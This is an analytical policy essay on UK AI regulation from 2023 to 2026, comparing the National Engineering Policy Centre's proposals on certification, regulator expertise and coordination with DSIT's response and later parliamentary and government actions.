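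DSIT considered certifying the people who check AI systems, certifying their processes (a bias audit, for example) and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people. It argued that certifying processes would be slow and expensive, and that many companies had opted out of a comparable cybersecurity scheme because of the cost. This is close to the NEPC's worry about incumbents, since large firms can absorb such costs more easily than small ones. DSIT added that technical standards for AI were still developing, so a certificate might imply a consensus that did not exist. Even for people, it thought a regulated professional body might be premature.

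The roadmap is much narrower than what the NEPC had proposed. It might eventually lead to certification for people who audit a hospital's diagnostic software, but not for the programmers who write the software or the doctors who rely on it. It also excludes certification of AI products. Starting with auditors is defensible, because a good auditor can catch the mistakes of many developers. But auditors depend on what companies show them, and DSIT reported that companies often withhold information for commercial reasons, an obstacle the NEPC had foreseen for public safety cases. DSIT cited IEEE 7001 as one possible remedy, mistakenly saying that it requires all government-funded AI systems to meet transparency standards. IEEE 7001 is voluntary and cannot impose duties on governments.

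The next step came in June 2026, when the government launched a consortium led by BCS. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives it an initial term of one year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information auditors need. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, from the technology trade association techUK, calls these the building blocks of a future certification scheme. The founding members include BSI, UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body) and Adam Leon Smith, but not the Academy or the NEPC. Several members would gain from more certification, because BSI sells it, UKAS accredits those who sell it, and BCS has long campaigned for professional registration. Their expertise is hard to do without, but the NEPC's warning about who sits on committees applies to this consortium too.

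BCS can cite public support for registration. The Engineering Council, which regulates the engineering profession, reported a BCS survey in which 82% of respondents wanted IT professionals in high-impact AI roles to be registered and held to independent standards. But progress has been slow. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, reported the same demand from BCS in September, more than three years after the roundtable. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

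Certification of companies has moved faster. An organisation can pay a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first body in the world to obtain this accreditation from UKAS. Earlier in the project, UKAS had named seven bodies that were close to completing the process and said that 12 more were applying. A 2025 standard covers the skills and independence of certification bodies. Writing about it in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, points out that auditing AI management takes technical, legal and ethical skills that one person rarely has together.

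UKAS has also extended its accreditation of PECB, a certification company, to cover the certification of individuals who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. This is the closest match so far to the NEPC's proposal, but a certificate in a management standard does not show that the holder can build a safe system.

An auditor certifying a manufacturer examines how the company manages AI, and need not establish how often a particular system fails. Buyers could easily misunderstand what the certificate means. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), for example, described the certification service as assurance that manufacturers' "AI systems" meet recognised governance benchmarks.

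A new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, part of an £11 million government fund for AI assurance, is responsible for measuring the systems themselves. In September 2026 the laboratory asked for evidence on which testing problems the centre should tackle first, and the call closed on 9 October. Crick (2026) noted in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far those results apply in the buyer's own setting.

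## Coordinating and equipping the regulators

The white paper left existing regulators to decide whether an AI system may go into use. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) accepted this arrangement but doubted that many regulators were ready for it.

### What the regulators lacked

The NEPC's first concern was a shortage of expertise. AI was changing so quickly that regulators struggled to understand it well enough to judge whether a company was complying with the rules. They competed with industry for a limited pool of specialists, and an organisation often had only a few people who knew about autonomous systems. Many regulators were trying to engage with developers early and join research projects with them, but neither side had enough time to learn which technical standards existed or how to apply them.

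Some new products also cross the boundaries between regulators. A robot that carries medicines across a public road and into a hospital ward, for example, could concern the regulators of vehicles, workplaces and medical devices. The NEPC warned that when products do not fit existing boundaries, they could be delayed, be less safe or face inconsistent rules. Regulators had no mandate to work together across sectors, and the inconsistent language of technical standards made cooperation harder.

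Regulators' answers to the consultation support much of this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported that regulators' technical expertise varied, and that more than a quarter of those who answered a question about support said more AI expertise would help them apply the government's principles. Regulators also said that some new risks did not fall clearly within any regulator's remit. Regulators have an interest in asking for more resources, and the NEPC had a smaller interest because it suggested that its members help design the training.

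A critique from the University of Bristol rejected the white paper's reliance on existing regulators, and some respondents to the consultation wanted a new AI regulator. The NEPC's diagnosis could support creating one, but a new body would have had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists and spend years learning what the Office for Nuclear Regulation already knows about reactors. For physical safety, the NEPC was probably right to build on existing regulators. The Bristol position is more persuasive for risks that fall between regulators' remits, since training a regulator does not give it responsibility for risks outside its field.

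### The statutory duty

In reply to question 7, the NEPC wrote that the proposed duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles "may not make much difference in practice". An Academy Fellow had spoken to a wide range of regulators, especially the Health and Safety Executive, and found a clear need for guidance on AI, so the NEPC concluded that regulators would probably adopt the principles, or be influenced by them, with or without a duty. In reply to question 8, however, it wrote that a flexible duty could help to strengthen the way regulators apply the principles.

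The two answers are in tension but do not contradict each other. A duty could help a little without removing the main obstacles, and the NEPC's second answer went on to discuss these, namely skills, time and coordination. The reasoning behind the first answer is weaker, because a regulator that wants guidance may still give AI lower priority than the work the law requires of it. The duty would matter most to a regulator that was reluctant or short of money, because its managers could more easily justify spending on a legal obligation than on a voluntary principle.

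Question 8 also asked whether a different statutory measure would work better, and the NEPC did not name one. A legal duty on regulators to cooperate was an obvious candidate, since the NEPC had complained that they had no mandate to do so. Instead, it asked the government to encourage cooperation.

Some regulators also needed more legal powers. A regulator that must have regard to transparency still cannot demand a company's test records unless another law allows it to. About a third of respondents told DSIT that further targeted legal measures were needed, and many suggested expanding regulators' powers. The NEPC did not raise the need for more powers, perhaps because the safety regulators it knew best could already demand evidence.

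Most respondents supported the duty, but in February 2024 DSIT decided not to introduce it yet, arguing that a voluntary approach was more adaptable. Its longer-term intention was unclear, because it said that it expected to introduce the duty after an initial period, then in the next paragraph that it would evaluate whether the duty was necessary. It also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers. The NEPC's lukewarm first answer would have given ministers little reason to introduce the duty sooner.

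### Work at the centre

The NEPC called the central functions "helpful" but not sufficient. A central government team could set a common framework but could not decide how much risk is acceptable in a nuclear plant or on a railway. Each regulator would have to write its own guidance on acceptable risk and on the evidence, including safety cases, it would need before approving a system.

DSIT had already recruited a team to monitor AI risks across the economy and planned a register of those risks as a single source for regulators and departments. It also published initial guidance on how regulators should apply the five principles. This guidance covered all sectors, so it could help a regulator get started but could not replace the detailed guidance that the NEPC wanted from regulators themselves.

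In finance, for example, that second kind of guidance has been slow to arrive. Law360's *Lax AI Policy In UK Finance Sector Risks Harm, MPs Warn* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee warned that the absence of clear guidance on AI could seriously harm consumers and the financial system. The committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, covering consumer protection and who in a firm is accountable when AI causes harm. The Financial Conduct Authority had been involved in the government's plans from early on, but this was evidently not enough to produce clear guidance.

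The NEPC wanted the Better Regulation Executive, a government unit, to work with the UK Regulators Network, through which regulators cooperate. Together they would build a community to tackle common problems. It thought researchers, professional bodies, standards developers, insurers and lawyers should collaborate with regulators too. It also suggested involving local authorities, because local policies could affect how people use AI. DSIT instead promised a steering committee of government representatives and key regulators by spring 2024. A smaller group can make decisions more easily, but this one left out insurers, who at the June 2023 roundtable had seemed to be deciding how safe farm robots had to be.

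The coordination problem outlasted the plan. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but that no single body coordinated them, so the steering committee had not filled that role.

DSIT also asked 14 regulators to publish updates on their approach to AI by 30 April 2024. Each update was to cover the regulator's actions, the risks in its sector, its plans for the next 12 months, and how its current capability compared with what it needed. The comparison was the most useful part of the request for the NEPC's purposes, because it would make skills shortages public.

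The 14 regulators included the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and the Office for Product Safety and Standards, so physical safety was well represented. None was a transport regulator, although transport was one of the two sectors the NEPC had studied in detail. This was partly because the Civil Aviation Authority was already preparing an AI strategy and the Department for Transport had a separate bill on self-driving vehicles. DSIT also encouraged other regulators to publish updates voluntarily.

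### Training and money

The NEPC wanted professional courses to teach regulators about AI, autonomous systems and the relevant standards. It suggested that the Institute for Regulators, then an emerging body, could design them with the NEPC's member organisations. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York had already run a similar course for regulators of shipping, medicines and vehicles.

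Training can help inspectors ask better questions, but it does not give them the expertise of a machine learning engineer. For deeper expertise, the white paper had proposed a central pool of AI experts whom regulators could share. The NEPC did not say whether it supported the pool, but replied that closer links between organisations would make the best use of scarce skills. That is true up to a point, but closer links do not increase the number of specialists, so ten regulators with two each would still have only twenty for all the work.

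Most respondents supported the pool, but DSIT dropped it and announced £10 million for regulators to develop their own skills and tools, especially those that knew least about AI. Regulators had told the department that they needed expertise in their own fields and support that respected their independence. Independence is a good objection to a pool run by ministers, since a regulator may have to rule on a system that the government itself has bought. The need for expertise in each field also fits the NEPC's view that much of the work has to happen sector by sector.

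However, £10 million was a small sum. Divided equally among the 14 regulators that DSIT had written to, it comes to about £714,000 each, which would pay for seven specialists for a year if each costs £100,000 including overheads. It would not allow a regulator to compete with AI companies on salary for long. DSIT recognised the problem and said that the government was exploring more flexible pay and conditions for regulators' specialists, as well as building on existing secondments. Better pay would have been a more direct response than a course to the competition for staff that the NEPC described.

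### Advice for developers

Skilled regulators are little help to a small company that does not know which one to ask. The NEPC had found that developers wanted a central guide to UK requirements, and it recommended a service like the AI Multi-Agency Advisory Service, which the NHS was setting up.

DSIT agreed and funded a pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, due to open in spring 2024. The four regulators behind it were Ofcom (communications), the Competition and Markets Authority (competition), the Financial Conduct Authority (financial services) and the Information Commissioner's Office (personal data). None of them regulates physical safety, so a company building a hospital robot could ask the hub how to handle patients' records, but would have to go elsewhere to ask what evidence it needed to show that the robot would not knock a patient over.

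DSIT had a practical reason to start with these four regulators, because they already worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. But DSIT also planned to use insights from the pilot in its wider framework, and it would learn little about robots from advice given to a lender or a social media company. The NEPC had proposed "living labs", in which people live and work alongside autonomous systems on a limited scale, mainly to find out whether the public would accept the technology. Such trials could also have shown safety regulators how people behave around a machine, which is hard to learn from a written application.

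### The turn to general-purpose AI

In its response, DSIT made a case for future binding rules on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. This was DSIT's largest departure from the white paper, and the NEPC had not answered any questions on the subject.

The response explained the problem with an invented example. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model learned from biased employment records, so the tool unfairly rejects a well-qualified candidate. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, although it is the least able to find or correct the fault. The foreign developer is the most able to do so but may face no legal consequences.

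DSIT suggested applying new rules to models above a threshold based on both the computing power used to train them and tests of their capabilities in risky areas. It expected to adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Developers of models above the threshold might have to manage risks more formally, disclose information about their training data or meet corporate governance standards.

The department would consider legislating only if voluntary commitments and existing legal powers were not enough, and if it was confident that rules would reduce the risks without unduly holding back innovation and competition. But it expected that every country would eventually need legislation. This was a significant change from the white paper, which had concentrated on how people use AI, and it exposed a limit to the NEPC's remedies. The NEPC had noticed that technology was blurring the lines between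 sectors and recommended training and cooperation, neither of which gives a British regulator power over a developer in California. But with rules for developers in place, a hospital regulator would still have to judge whether a particular device is safe for patients, so the NEPC's requests were as relevant as before.

### Reorganisation without an AI law

The UK had not passed a general AI law by late 2026. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for legislation, did not include an AI bill. On 4 June, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked the government to assess the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Hansard, 2026).

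The next month the government broke up the department that had written the white paper. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to an enlarged business department, and online safety to the culture department. A new AI Taskforce would serve the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

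This could help or hurt regulators. The Cabinet Office is better placed than a single department to make other departments cooperate, as the NEPC had wanted. But the taskforce's stated purpose was to drive AI strategy for growth, prosperity and public services, and the announcement did not mention DSIT's work on coordinating and training regulators. Staff who move between departments can also lose the contacts that this work depends on.

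Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted more than a reorganisation. In September it called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that a single regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have the power to enforce the rules. Bristol and the engineers had already disagreed about this. The committee was concerned with human rights, and people whose rights are affected may not know that AI influenced a decision, let alone which regulator to complain to. One clearly identified body would help them more than it would help a nuclear operator, which knows its regulator well.

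The government did not commit itself. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a Commons committee on 23 September that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and was still considering the full range of interventions.

On 19 October it tabled a narrower measure, an amendment adding an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the amendment went much further, giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both descriptions may be right, since investigating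 an incident may require examining the system that caused it.

The bill was still before Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered amendments from the Lords, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even on its broadest reading, a clause in a cyber security bill is unlikely to help a regulator assess a self-driving car that fails to detect pedestrians at night when no hacker is involved.

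The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The country had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and nobody had to report incidents. The AI Security Institute depended on companies' cooperation and could not insist on seeing a model before release. The government had also not defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable, a gap that contributors to the engineers' roundtable had pointed out in 2023.

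The MPs recommended a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The NEPC had considered a very different duty, which would only have required regulators to take the principles into account. A duty on developers would apply to the people who can change the product, but someone would still have to judge whether they had done enough. The committee accepted that AI safety is unmanageable unless the government can assemble people with the right skills, so the shortage of specialists would limit the new law too.

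Ministers continued to resist a general law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported on 7 December that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had warned that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models. The NEPC had made a similar argument in 2023 against standards unique to Britain. But it had also wanted the UK to decide how to apply international standards at home, and British regulators can do that without waiting for a treaty. If Smith is right about the reach of the October clause, Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with it, because the government was then seeking powers over foreign AI companies on its own. The Commons committee recommended domestic legislation and also asked for evidence on how the UK could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety.
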